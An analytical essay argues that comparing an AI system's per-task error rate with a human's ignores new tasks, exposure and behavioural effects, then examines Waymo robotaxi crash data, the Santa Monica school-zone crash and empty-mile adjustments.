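# Why "safer than a human" arguments fail when AI creates new kinds of tasks

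## The argument and what it assumes

A "safer than a human" argument defends the use of an AI system by comparing its mistakes with those of people who do the same work. Makers of self-driving cars compare crashes per mile. In medicine, the comparison is usually per case, such as missed cancers per thousand scans. For AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step computer tasks with little supervision), it is per completed job or per action. If the AI does better than people, the argument goes, then using it will reduce harm, and people will die if it is withheld. The human performance used in the comparison, whether measured or modelled, is called the *human baseline*.

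Comparing an AI system with a human is a sensible way to find out which does a given task with less harm. But AI systems rarely just take over tasks that humans already do. A cheap driverless ride can attract passengers who would otherwise have stayed at home or taken a train, and some people ask a chatbot medical questions that they would never have taken to a doctor. No human driver or doctor would have done these extra tasks, so being safer than a human at them does not establish whether they increase or reduce harm.

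### The argument

The usability researcher Nielsen (2023) argues in *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human* that an AI passes at a specific task if it beats the average of the people who normally do it, rated on the same measure. Nielsen then takes the drop in injury claims per mile that an insurer found for Waymo's driverless cars, applies the same percentage to all road deaths in the world, and counts the result as deaths that delay would cause. The moral version of the argument, that anything slowing automation harms the people who die in the meantime, predates the robotaxi business. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) treats it as perhaps the strongest objection to doing any ethics research on automated cars.

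Similar reasoning appears outside transport and healthcare. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. They observe that evaluators often compare an AI system with an existing process that nobody formally certified, and so infer that the system is safe because it is "no worse than baseline". Their case study is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders.

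Written out, the argument is short:

1. When a person does a task of this kind, it causes *h* harms on average.
2. When the AI does it, it causes *a* harms on average, and *a* is smaller than *h*.
3. So deploying the AI reduces harm.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because the premises concern a single task while the conclusion concerns everything that happens once the system is in use. The argument therefore needs five assumptions that people seldom state: the AI does the same tasks as people did, it does the same number of them, its failures cause the same kinds of harm, that harm falls on the same people, and everyone else behaves as before.

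### What has to stay the same

The argument probably depends most on the assumption about numbers. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) states openly that every kilometre a safer automated vehicle does not drive "is a kilometer driven by a human" who may be drunk, distracted or exhausted. That is true for a commuter who swaps one car for another, but not for someone who would otherwise have walked. Nielsen makes the same assumption when estimating the lives saved, but also praises AI because it "scales" and humans don't, which is a reason to expect the number of tasks to grow.

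Traffic engineers call the missing quantity *exposure*, meaning the amount of activity that can cause harm: miles driven, cases handled, actions taken. California has more crashes than Rhode Island, but it also has more vehicles covering more miles, and the Federal Highway Administration's *Modeling Intersection Crash Counts and Traffic Volume* (1997) describes exposure as the scale factor that corrects for this. Dividing harm by exposure gives the *per-task rate*. Multiplying the rate by the exposure, and summing over everyone affected, gives the total harm. A rate works well for comparing two drivers because it removes the difference in how much they drive. But when a deployment changes how much driving there is, the rate leaves out the effect of that change on total harm. Litman (2025), in *A New Traffic Safety Paradigm*, therefore counts total vehicle travel as a risk factor in its own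 right.

Even tasks with the same name may differ. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen imagine a new automated car with modern safety features driving on empty city streets in fair weather. It is compared with a human average that includes twelve-year-old cars, snow, bad secondary roads and some impaired drivers. The car might come out safer in that comparison even if its computer is not the better driver.

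An average rate also doesn't show whether harms occur separately or in clusters. Human drivers mostly err one at a time and for unrelated reasons. Copies of one AI system share software, so a single fault can make many of them fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Koopman and Widen give the example of a defective update that causes a cluster of severe crashes before the company can withdraw it. A forecast that treats failures as random and independent would not account for this risk, however many safe miles it was based on.

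Harm can also shift from one group to another, and a single total cannot show this *risk transfer*. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a hypothetical case in which affluent robotaxi riders face no risk of death while the risk to pedestrians triples. Total deaths fall, but people who cannot afford the rides are in more danger than before.

Automated cars may also change how other people behave. Planetizen's *Autonomous Vehicle Reality* lists less careful pedestrians among the new risks, and Changing Lanes expects opportunists to exploit a car they know is cautious. People who work alongside an AI change their behaviour too. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports a study whose researchers concluded that good AI performance and brief training are not enough, and that organisations have to evaluate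 the algorithm and its users together. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, AI help improves results in some situations and worsens them in others, and experts often struggle to notice the AI's mistakes and recover from them.

### The accounting

The AI's tasks fall into two groups. A *replaced task* is one that a person would otherwise have done, and a *new task* is one that happens only because the AI is available. *S* is the number of replaced tasks, and *N* is the number of new ones.

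The new tasks take the place of something as well, even if it is only an evening at home. What would have happened without the deployment is the *counterfactual*, and *c* is the harm that it would have held for each new task. So without the AI, people doing the replaced tasks would have caused *Sh* harms, and whatever the new tasks displaced would have caused *Nc*. With the AI, every task of either group causes *a*, which makes (*S* + *N*)*a* in all. Subtract the harm without the AI from the harm with it, add a term *E* for the change in harm that comes from other people altering their behaviour, and the result is:

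**Change in harm = S(a − h) + N(a − c) + E**

A negative number means less harm. Each harm should count only once. If *a* comes from field data on people who had already adjusted to the AI, it includes part of the behavioural effect, so *E* should exclude that part.

The human comparison measures *a* − *h* and nothing else on the line. How far this carries depends on the other quantities, and a rearrangement of the same sum makes the dependence easier to see:

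**Change in harm = (S + N)(a − h) + N(h − c) + E**

Here (*S* + *N*)(*a* − *h*) is the saving claimed by someone who credits the AI with avoiding a human's mistakes on every task it does. The rest is the error in that claim. The error is zero if there are no new tasks and nobody changes their behaviour, or if the new tasks displace something exactly as harmful as a person doing them.

Official models can have the same gap. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Benefits Estimation Model for Automated Vehicle Operations* computes the safety benefit of a vehicle technology by multiplying the yearly number of baseline crashes by the technology's effectiveness at avoiding them. In the terms above, the baseline crashes are *Sh* and the effectiveness is 1 − *a*/*h*, so the product is *S*(*h* − *a*), which is the saving on replaced tasks alone. The basic equation leaves out other effects that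 the report discusses elsewhere, including more trips by people who cannot drive, empty trips by cars on their way to a passenger, and the behaviour of other road users.

Kalra and Groves (2017) make a more careful version of the argument in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. Their model compares road deaths in futures with and without automated vehicles, and its user has to enter an assumption about how the vehicles change demand for travel. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports that early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios they ran, partly because, in the model, cars can improve sooner if they reach the road sooner. Counting exposure therefore need not overturn the conclusion, but it makes the conclusion depend on inputs that a reader can dispute.

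### A toy example

Suppose people do a million tasks a year and cause 10 harms (all numbers in this example are invented). An AI does the same tasks and causes 5 harms per million. It is twice as safe as a person, and the usual argument treats that as settling the question. But because the AI is also cheap, the number of tasks triples to three million. One million of these are replaced tasks and two million are new.

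With the AI there are now 15 harms a year. Whether that is good or bad news depends on *c*:

| Harms that each million new tasks displaces (*c*) | Total without the AI | Total with the AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| 2.5 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 8 | 26 | 15 | −11 |
| 10 | 30 | 15 | −15 |

If the new tasks replace nothing harmful, harms rise from 10 to 15, even though the AI is safer than a person at every task. If each million of them replaces something that caused 8 harms, total harm falls by 11, but only 5 of that comes from the tasks that people used to do. The enthusiast's figure, a saving of 15, is correct only in the bottom row, where *c* equals *h*. The AI and its score against the human baseline are the same in all four rows.

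*E* is zero in the table. If people nearby trusted the AI too much and had 4 more accidents of their own as a result, every figure in the last column would go up by 4. The saving of 11 accidents would shrink to 7, and the break-even case would become a net increase of 4 accidents.

When *c* and *E* are both zero, total harm stays below its old level as long as the number of tasks grows by a factor of less than *h*/*a*, which here is 2. Planetizen gives an example that doesn't involve AI. A parent who drives a teenager around crashes less often per mile than the teenager would, but makes extra journeys to drop the teenager off. If that doubles the miles, and the teenager's crash rate is twice the parent's, the number of crashes stays the same. If an AI were ten times as safe as a person, its tasks could multiply almost tenfold before total harm rose above its old level. The omission therefore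 matters most for systems that are only modestly safer than people and become very popular.

These sums also assume that *a* stays at 5 however many tasks there are, but real accident rates may change with the number of tasks. On a given stretch of road, the number of times that a car meets an oncoming car grows with the square of the traffic, according to the Federal Highway Administration, so the opportunities for a head-on crash grow faster than the miles driven. *Exposure and accident rate* argues more generally that accidents are rarely proportional to use, so the same road or vehicle will have different accident rates at different intensities of use. *Can a safety-in-numbers effect and a hazard-in-numbers effect co-exist* concludes that a single data set can show both accidents rising more slowly than traffic and accidents rising faster. A rate from a small trial is therefore an uncertain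 guide to the rate for a large fleet.

### Too lenient or too strict

When *c* is smaller than *h*, the human baseline is too lenient because it counts mistakes that no person was going to make as mistakes the AI prevented. If someone takes a trip only because it is cheap, and would otherwise have stayed home or taken a bus, the trip displaces very little danger. Comparing it with a human-driven trip overstates the safety benefit.

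The opposite error gets less attention from critics of AI, and I see no reason to think it rarer.

 

Suppose the AI causes 12 harms per million tasks and a person causes 10, so the AI fails the test. Suppose also that its two million new tasks go to people who would otherwise have had no help, which would have caused 20 harms per million tasks. Each year, the AI then adds 2 harms on the tasks it takes over from humans and prevents 16 on the new tasks. Deploying it prevents 14 harms a year overall, even though it failed the comparison with humans.

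One Useful Thing's *The Best Available Human Standard* proposes a comparison that allows for this. It compares the best available AI with the best human who could help then and there, and for many people that human "is nobody". This standard is closer to the counterfactual than an average professional is, but the consequences of having nobody depend on the task, since a drive that nobody makes cannot end in a crash, while a patient whose infection nobody treats may die. The essay did not recommend the AI of its day for medicine, education or mental health, on the grounds that the systems could not yet do the work well or safely.

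Some risks have no human performer to compare the AI with. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk without language models and then estimates the *marginal risk* that their use adds. This baseline fits new tasks better because it is a world without the AI rather than one with a person in its place. The method still needs an exception for scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI, because those have no baseline.

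A deployment may be justified even if it increases total harm. Koopman argues that cheaper automated vehicles could increase total road deaths even if they are moderately safer per mile, and would rather judge them by harm per person than per mile. A reader of Koopman's essay replied that trips people would not otherwise take have value, and that somebody has to weigh this value against the added risk. The reader noted that strictly enforced low speed limits on motorways would also prevent crashes, but society would not accept them.

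The reply seems right, and the formula counts only harms, so it cannot settle the matter. In the top row of the table, 5 more harms come with two million more tasks that somebody wanted done, and a few of those may be hospital visits by people who cannot drive. But anyone who defends the deployment this way has replaced the claim that the AI reduces harm with the claim that its benefits are worth the harm it adds. A lower error rate than a human's is not evidence for the second claim. It also matters who bears the harm. More driving endangers other people on the road as well as the passenger who wanted the trip, which is why Litman holds that people become safer when their neighbours drive less.

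## Robotaxi crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo, which runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, has the best-documented claim to be safer than human drivers. It publishes both its mileage and its crashes, so anyone can calculate its crash rate per mile and compare it with a human rate. This comparison gives *a* − *h* in the formula for the change in harm.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's September 2026 update covers 271.3 million driverless miles, up to the end of June. Almost 90% of them were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the rest were in Austin and Atlanta. The human baseline is the average driver in the same places.

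| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes where average drivers would have had about 1,020. They had 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death where average drivers would have had 58.

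The improvement varies a lot with the type of crash. Average drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88. That makes sense, since a computer can keep its own car from running a red light but can do much less about the driver behind it.

To calculate a human crash rate for comparison, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles so far. They then weight the human crash rate in each area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. If Waymo drives a tenth of its miles in one dense district, that district's rate gets a tenth of the weight.

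They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, which changes the result. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company's records list each of its own vehicles that crashes, so 3.3 is the right figure to compare them with. Using 1.9 would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

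Some differences remain. For example, human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the hour because the human mileage data are annual averages. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow, so the results don't show how safely its cars drive in snow.

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers, most recently one by Kusano and colleagues (2025) covering 56.7 million miles. Kusano and colleagues designed their study to comply with the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a set of good practices for such studies. One of its recommendations is to report crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, because the same increase in miles per crash can correspond to very different reductions in crashes. An increase of 250,000 miles per crash cuts the crash rate by a quarter when the starting point is 750,000, but by half when it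 is 250,000.

*Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, quotes Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who studies road safety, as saying that Waymo has "been the best of the companies doing this". The article attributes the difficulty of comparing crash rates mainly to the data on human drivers. Waymo's sensors record its own crashes, but people often don't report theirs, and crash rates differ between areas.

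### The insurance institute's study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. They chose their own human baseline and judged the crashes themselves. The comparison still isn't fully independent, because the mileage data comes from Waymo, and Teoh and Kidd wrote the RAVE checklist with Waymo researchers.

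The researchers started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), between July 2021 and December 2024. Many reports covered the same event. For example, General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise each filed a report on every Cruise incident. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 239 that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm hitting a car. They also dropped two that had no usable description, which left 736.

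Most of these were very minor. Until 2025 companies had to report almost any contact, whereas drivers rarely call the police about a scratched bumper. So the three researchers read the description of each incident and asked whether "a reasonable person" would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. At least two had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups. Of those 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars, 64 of them with no human driver in the car.

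Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in this period, so the 64 crashes come to 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 per million, also excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

The result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers judged that people would report. The sample contains 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars. Counting all of them gives 7.4 per million miles, which is worse than the human rate, but that comparison is unfair because it includes every scrape by a Waymo and only those human crashes that reached the police. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes. Waymo's true rate would match that only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 incidents they left out, or 45%. An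 error of that size seems unlikely, because police had some involvement in only 16% of the incidents, across all companies, that the researchers judged not reportable. If they had counted only the crashes they judged definitely reportable, Waymo's rate would have been 88% lower than the human rate.

The results for individual cities are less consistent:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
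|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

In Austin, the apparent exception, Waymo's crash rate was 3% above the human rate, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have had 1.9 over that distance. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and it reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than the human baseline.

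The San Francisco result is harder to explain, and police records may be part of the reason. More than half of the human crashes recorded there involved an injury, compared with under 30% in Phoenix, so Bay Area records may miss more minor crashes, which would make human drivers look safer. Arizona also sets a lower damage threshold for police reports, $300 against California's $1,000. The difference in area matters too, because Waymo's cars kept roughly to the city of San Francisco, while the human figure covers the whole urban region, including Oakland.

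Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers in San Francisco have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and most of the remaining difference probably comes from its weighting towards the dense streets where its cars mostly drive. The robotaxi's crash rate is lower in both comparisons, by 76% and 90%, but the number of injuries avoided depends heavily on which human rate is right.

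Waymo's car was the striking vehicle in 11 of the 64 crashes, and the researchers thought it was or might have been the main contributor in 10. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles at a 91% lower rate than human drivers did. Their rate of being rear-ended was 40% lower, but with only 13 such crashes the true difference could be zero. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the company probably couldn't have prevented most of them.

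The study included too few crashes to show much about the risk to people outside cars. It had one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Waymo's cyclist crash rate was higher than the human rate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Waymo's larger data set is more informative, with 7 pedestrian injury crashes where average drivers would have had 93, and 9 cyclist injury crashes where they would have had 65.

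### Unreported crashes, missing miles and deaths

According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), people fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. This makes human drivers look safer than they are, so a comparison that ignores it is biased against robotaxis. Waymo corrects for it only in the figure for any reported injury, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to roughly 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. The uncorrected figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries show reductions at least as large. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* emphasizes this agreement, putting the reduction at around 80% to 90% for a wide range of measures. Underreporting of human crashes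 is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate, so "robotaxis are safer than human drivers" is a claim about Waymo alone. Other companies have to report their crashes, but no federal rule makes them report their miles. Teoh and colleagues found 41 reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars, but without the mileage nobody can tell whether that record is good or bad. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, the month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Waymo may well be unrepresentative of the industry, because a company with a good record has more reason to publish its miles than one with a bad record.

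Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion even about Waymo. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would average 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, with about a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo's lack of fatal crashes in the study period is therefore weak evidence that it is safer.

If the same rate applies, average human drivers would have about 6 fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo doesn't list deaths separately because it says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It counts them with serious injuries, a category that contains 3 crashes, so at most 3 were fatal, apart from any whose police reports hadn't arrived. But if all 3 were fatal, average human drivers would still have 3 or fewer fatal crashes over the same distance about 15% of the time by chance.

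Waymo also has indirect evidence that its cars would reduce deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Together with the large fall in serious injuries, this makes a fall in deaths likely. But the simulation is Waymo's own, and crash statistics haven't yet confirmed that fall.

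### Which human?

All these figures use the average driver as the benchmark, and that average includes impaired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that a crash rate below this benchmark doesn't by itself make a deployment "safe". They consider both how people actually drive and how well a person could drive to be legitimate comparisons.

A robotaxi's effect on total harm depends on how it compares with whoever would otherwise have driven the trip. Often that is a taxi or ride-hailing driver, who may be safer or less safe than average. Waymo knows of no public data that would allow a full comparison with such drivers. But to match Waymo, they would need to have less than a fifth of the average driver's injury crashes per mile, which is hard to believe of people who spend all day in city traffic.

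The age of the cars explains little of the difference in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers, though Koopman and Widen's concern about comparing a new car with twelve-year-old ones is sound in principle. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

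A stricter baseline is a driver who is always paying attention. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) introduced a computer model of such a driver, called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict). The model estimates when an attentive person would react to a danger and how they would brake or swerve. The comparison has to be simulated because no one drives this attentively all the time, so there are no crash statistics to use.

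The robotaxi's lead is smaller against an attentive driver. Scanlon (2026), a Waymo researcher, reports on 16 simulated conflicts caused by other drivers' dangerous behavior. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and the attentive driver prevented 10. The software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and the attentive driver removed 84%, so the software still left less than half as much risk (7% against 16%). Sixteen cases is a small sample, and all of them test how well a driver responds to danger created by someone else.

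### The Santa Monica crash

On the morning of January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger at the school. It was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a stretch where the limit was 15 mph. The girl got out of the last car in a queue on the other side of the road and ran across from behind a large SUV.

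Waymo presented the crash as evidence for its system. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl, while a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. Even if the estimate is right, it only compares two drivers who arrive at the same place at the same speed. The modelled human can brake later than the robotaxi but cannot slow down earlier.

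Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects to this omission. Near a school at drop-off time, with children about and stopped cars blocking the view, a careful driver slows down before anyone runs out. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. NHTSA raised a similar question when it opened an investigation into whether the car used appropriate caution so close to the school (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

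By a rough calculation, the Waymo would have stopped before reaching her if it had been doing 15 mph, the limit on the stretch it had just left, and had braked just as hard over the same distance. Steady braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces the square by 253, which is more than the square of 15 (225). The modelled human slowed only from 17 mph to 14 mph, a reduction of 93, and would have needed to be doing about 11 mph to hit her at 6 mph or less.

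These calculations are crude. They leave out the shorter distance a slower car covers before the driver reacts, which would help both the Waymo and the human driver, and they ignore that the girl would have moved by the time a slower car arrived. But they make the disagreement more specific. Waymo's faster reaction had about the same effect as a human slowing from 17 mph to 11, and the dispute is over whether a careful person would have slowed that much, as some parents on a school run certainly do and many don't.

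The newsletter Changing Lanes raises an objection to Koopman's standard. If people decide what counted as careful only after a crash, they can always say that the car should have been going slower, and no automated car could ever be cleared. Changing Lanes argues that the objection doesn't work for Santa Monica, because any experienced driver would have recognised the signs of danger beforehand. It suggests setting fixed rules for obvious places such as school zones, and asking regulators to commit that a bad outcome elsewhere won't automatically count as a fault. This seems right, and engineers can also test whether a car follows a speed rule near schools before anyone gets hurt.

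Five months after the crash, Waymo (2026) introduced a more ambitious model of a human driver, the Reference Driver (ReD), developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly estimates when a person would react, while ReD is meant to cover the whole process, including how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids conflict altogether. If it can do that, it could represent the driver Koopman has in mind.

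*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driver that estimates another car's movement from how quickly the car grows in view. It predicts several paths the car might take, giving more weight to those that follow the rules of the road. It keeps to its plan as long as events roughly match its predictions. When accumulated surprise passes a threshold, it searches a limited number of options for a new plan, with a short delay for moving a foot between the pedals.

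Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two emergencies, a car ahead braking suddenly and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. Without further changes, the model closely reproduced what people did when a car failed to give way at an intersection. That is good evidence about how people respond to other vehicles in an emergency, but none of the three scenarios involves a pedestrian, let alone a child hidden behind an SUV. The model builds on an earlier one that handled blocked views, so the approach might extend to the Santa Monica case.

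Somebody would still have to decide how careful the simulated driver should be. It trades off speed against a safe margin, and the weight given to each determines how much it slows near a school. Researchers could set the weights using data on careful drivers near schools, but they would first have to decide which drivers count as careful. Waymo has an interest in the answer because it makes both the car and the human model it compares the car with. It has released the research code for non-commercial use, so academics can at least try other settings.

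### What this means for replaced miles

This argument about ideal drivers barely affects the replaced miles. When a Waymo takes over a trip from an ordinary motorist, its crash risk replaces the motorist's, and the records are good enough to show that the motorist's is much higher. On ordinary streets in the cities studied, replacing human-driven miles with Waymo miles probably reduces injury crashes by about 80%. There is no comparable evidence for freeways, snow or other companies' cars.

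The absolute saving is less certain than the percentage. Per million replaced miles, *a* − *h* is about −3.1 injury crashes on Waymo's figures but only −1.2 on the insurance institute's, because the two human baselines differ so much. The absolute figure is needed to work out whether the savings on replaced miles outweigh the harm from any new miles.

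## Extra and empty robotaxi miles

A lower crash rate per mile reduces total crashes only if robotaxis don't add too many miles. Some extra miles come from people who travel more because rides have become cheap or easy. Others are driven empty, because a robotaxi has to drive to each passenger and either park or keep driving between rides.

### How much extra driving cancels a lower rate

As in the toy example, robotaxis whose extra miles don't replace anything dangerous break even when they drive *h*/*a* miles for every human mile they replace. If their crash rate is lower than the human rate by a fraction *r*, they break even at 1/(1 − *r*) miles per human mile replaced.

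| Reduction in crash rate | Robotaxi miles per replaced mile at break-even | Extra driving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 11% |
| 35% (Waymo in San Francisco, insurance institute) | 1.54 | 54% |
| 68% (Waymo in all four cities, insurance institute) | 3.1 | about 210% |
| 82% (injury crashes, Waymo's own figures) | 5.6 | about 460% |

Driving would have to roughly triple to cancel the 68% lower crash rate found by the insurance institute, a figure that depends on its researchers' judgement of which crashes people would have reported. A car that is 10% safer than average loses its advantage with 11% more driving, and a short detour to each pick-up could easily add that much.

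The table shows extra driving relative to the human miles that the robotaxis replace, not to all the traffic in a city. A small fleet could drive three miles for each one it replaces without noticeably changing the city's total.

### Miles with nobody in the car

California requires robotaxi companies to report their activity every quarter. Most of the public version is blacked out, but the monthly totals are visible. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) adds up Waymo's totals from August 2023 to December 2025. Over that period, Waymo's cars made 13.8 million trips and drove 86.3 million miles in the state. The reports divide the miles into three stages: waiting or repositioning, driving to a passenger who has booked, and carrying the passenger. The cars carried passengers for 53.6% of the miles and were empty for the rest.

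That share was 36% in the first month of commercial service. It rose as the fleet grew, then levelled off at 55% to 57% from the middle of 2025. The drive to the pick-up point became a steadily smaller part of the total, probably because a bigger fleet is more likely to have a car nearby. The waiting and repositioning miles fluctuated with no clear trend. The empty distance per trip fell from about 5.1 miles to 2.8.

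Conventional ride-hailing has a similar share of empty miles. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that Uber and Lyft drivers cover more than 40% of their miles without a paying passenger. Central management could help robotaxis reduce this share, but their starting locations are a disadvantage. Abdelhalim told Streetsblog SF's *Why, Robot* that robotaxis have to spread out from depots, whereas human drivers start from home and are already scattered around the city.

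In the same article, the transport writer David Zipper says that the empty miles "seem to counteract the safety claims" of robotaxi companies. In the insurance institute's study, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. If only 53.6% of Waymo's miles carry a passenger, its rate is roughly 1.28 / 0.536, or 2.4 crashes per million occupied miles. That would reduce Waymo's advantage from 68% to about 41%, which is still substantial.

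Waymo does worse in San Francisco, where its rate was 1.56, or 2.9 per million occupied miles. The second figure is about 21% above the human rate of 2.40. But that human rate is probably too low for a fair comparison, partly because the police records have gaps. For crashes with injuries, where missing records should matter less, Waymo's San Francisco rate is still 54% below the human rate after the same adjustment.

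The two data sets don't match well. The crash data cover four cities from July 2021 to December 2024, and more than half of the miles were in Phoenix. The occupancy figures cover only California and are from a year later, when Waymo was using its cars more efficiently. The occupied share during the crash study may well have been lower than 53.6%, which would make the adjusted rate higher than 2.4.

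Empty miles matter a lot to the comparison when a robotaxi takes a passenger out of their own car, but hardly at all when it takes one out of an Uber. A private car always has an occupant, because somebody has to drive it, so its crash rate seems to need no adjustment. An Uber on the way to a pick-up carries only a driver who is travelling to reach the passenger, so for the passenger that mile is as empty as a robotaxi's. If 40% of ride-hailing miles are empty and the drivers crash as often as average, conventional ride-hailing has about 6.8 crashes per million passenger miles. Waymo's adjusted rate of 2.4 is 65% lower.

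Some private miles are also empty in this sense. When a parent drives a child to school and comes home alone, the trip home happens only because the child couldn't drive.

### Why empty cars have fewer injuries

Empty miles can lower the injury figures even if the car doesn't drive any better. Suppose two cars collide, each carrying one person, and each person has an independent 10% chance of being hurt. The chance that at least one of them is hurt is 19%. If one car is empty and everything else about the crash is the same, the chance is 10%.

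Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used federal crash reports from all robotaxi companies to measure how often the robotaxi was empty when it crashed. The reports have no field for the number of people in the car, but the question about seat belts allows the answer that there was no passenger. After filtering out minor incidents, Jang found that the robotaxi was empty in 52.1% of 167 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024. Teoh and colleagues had found 48% for Waymo alone.

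| Vehicle | Crashes in which anyone was injured |
|---|---|
| Driverless, all | 28.1% |
| Driverless, empty | 13.8% |
| Driverless, occupied | 43.8% |
| Human-driven | 65.6% |

The gap in crash severity between driverless and human-driven cars is 37.5 percentage points across all driverless crashes and 21.8 points across those in which the driverless car was occupied. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent gap.

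The remaining difference is a sign that robotaxi crashes are milder even with a passenger on board, though it comes from only 80 crashes. Jang points out that occupied cars may also take different routes from empty ones and drive at different speeds and times of day.

Waymo's injury record shouldn't be discounted by 42%, because Jang compares injuries per crash and doesn't measure crashes per mile. The insurance institute's data allow a rough correction. Of the 33 crashes with people in the Waymo, 15 had an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 6 of the 31 crashes in which it was empty. Counting unknown outcomes as injuries for both Waymo and human drivers, Waymo's injury rate was 75% below the human one. If crashes with empty cars had led to injuries as often as crashes with occupied ones, it would have been 66% below. Occupancy therefore explains some of Waymo's lower injury rate,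 but most of the difference remains after the correction.

The same data weakly suggest that Waymo's cars drive no differently when empty. About 48% of Waymo's crashes involved an empty car, and about 46% of its California miles were empty. The two figures come from different samples, but one would expect them to be similar because the same software is driving.

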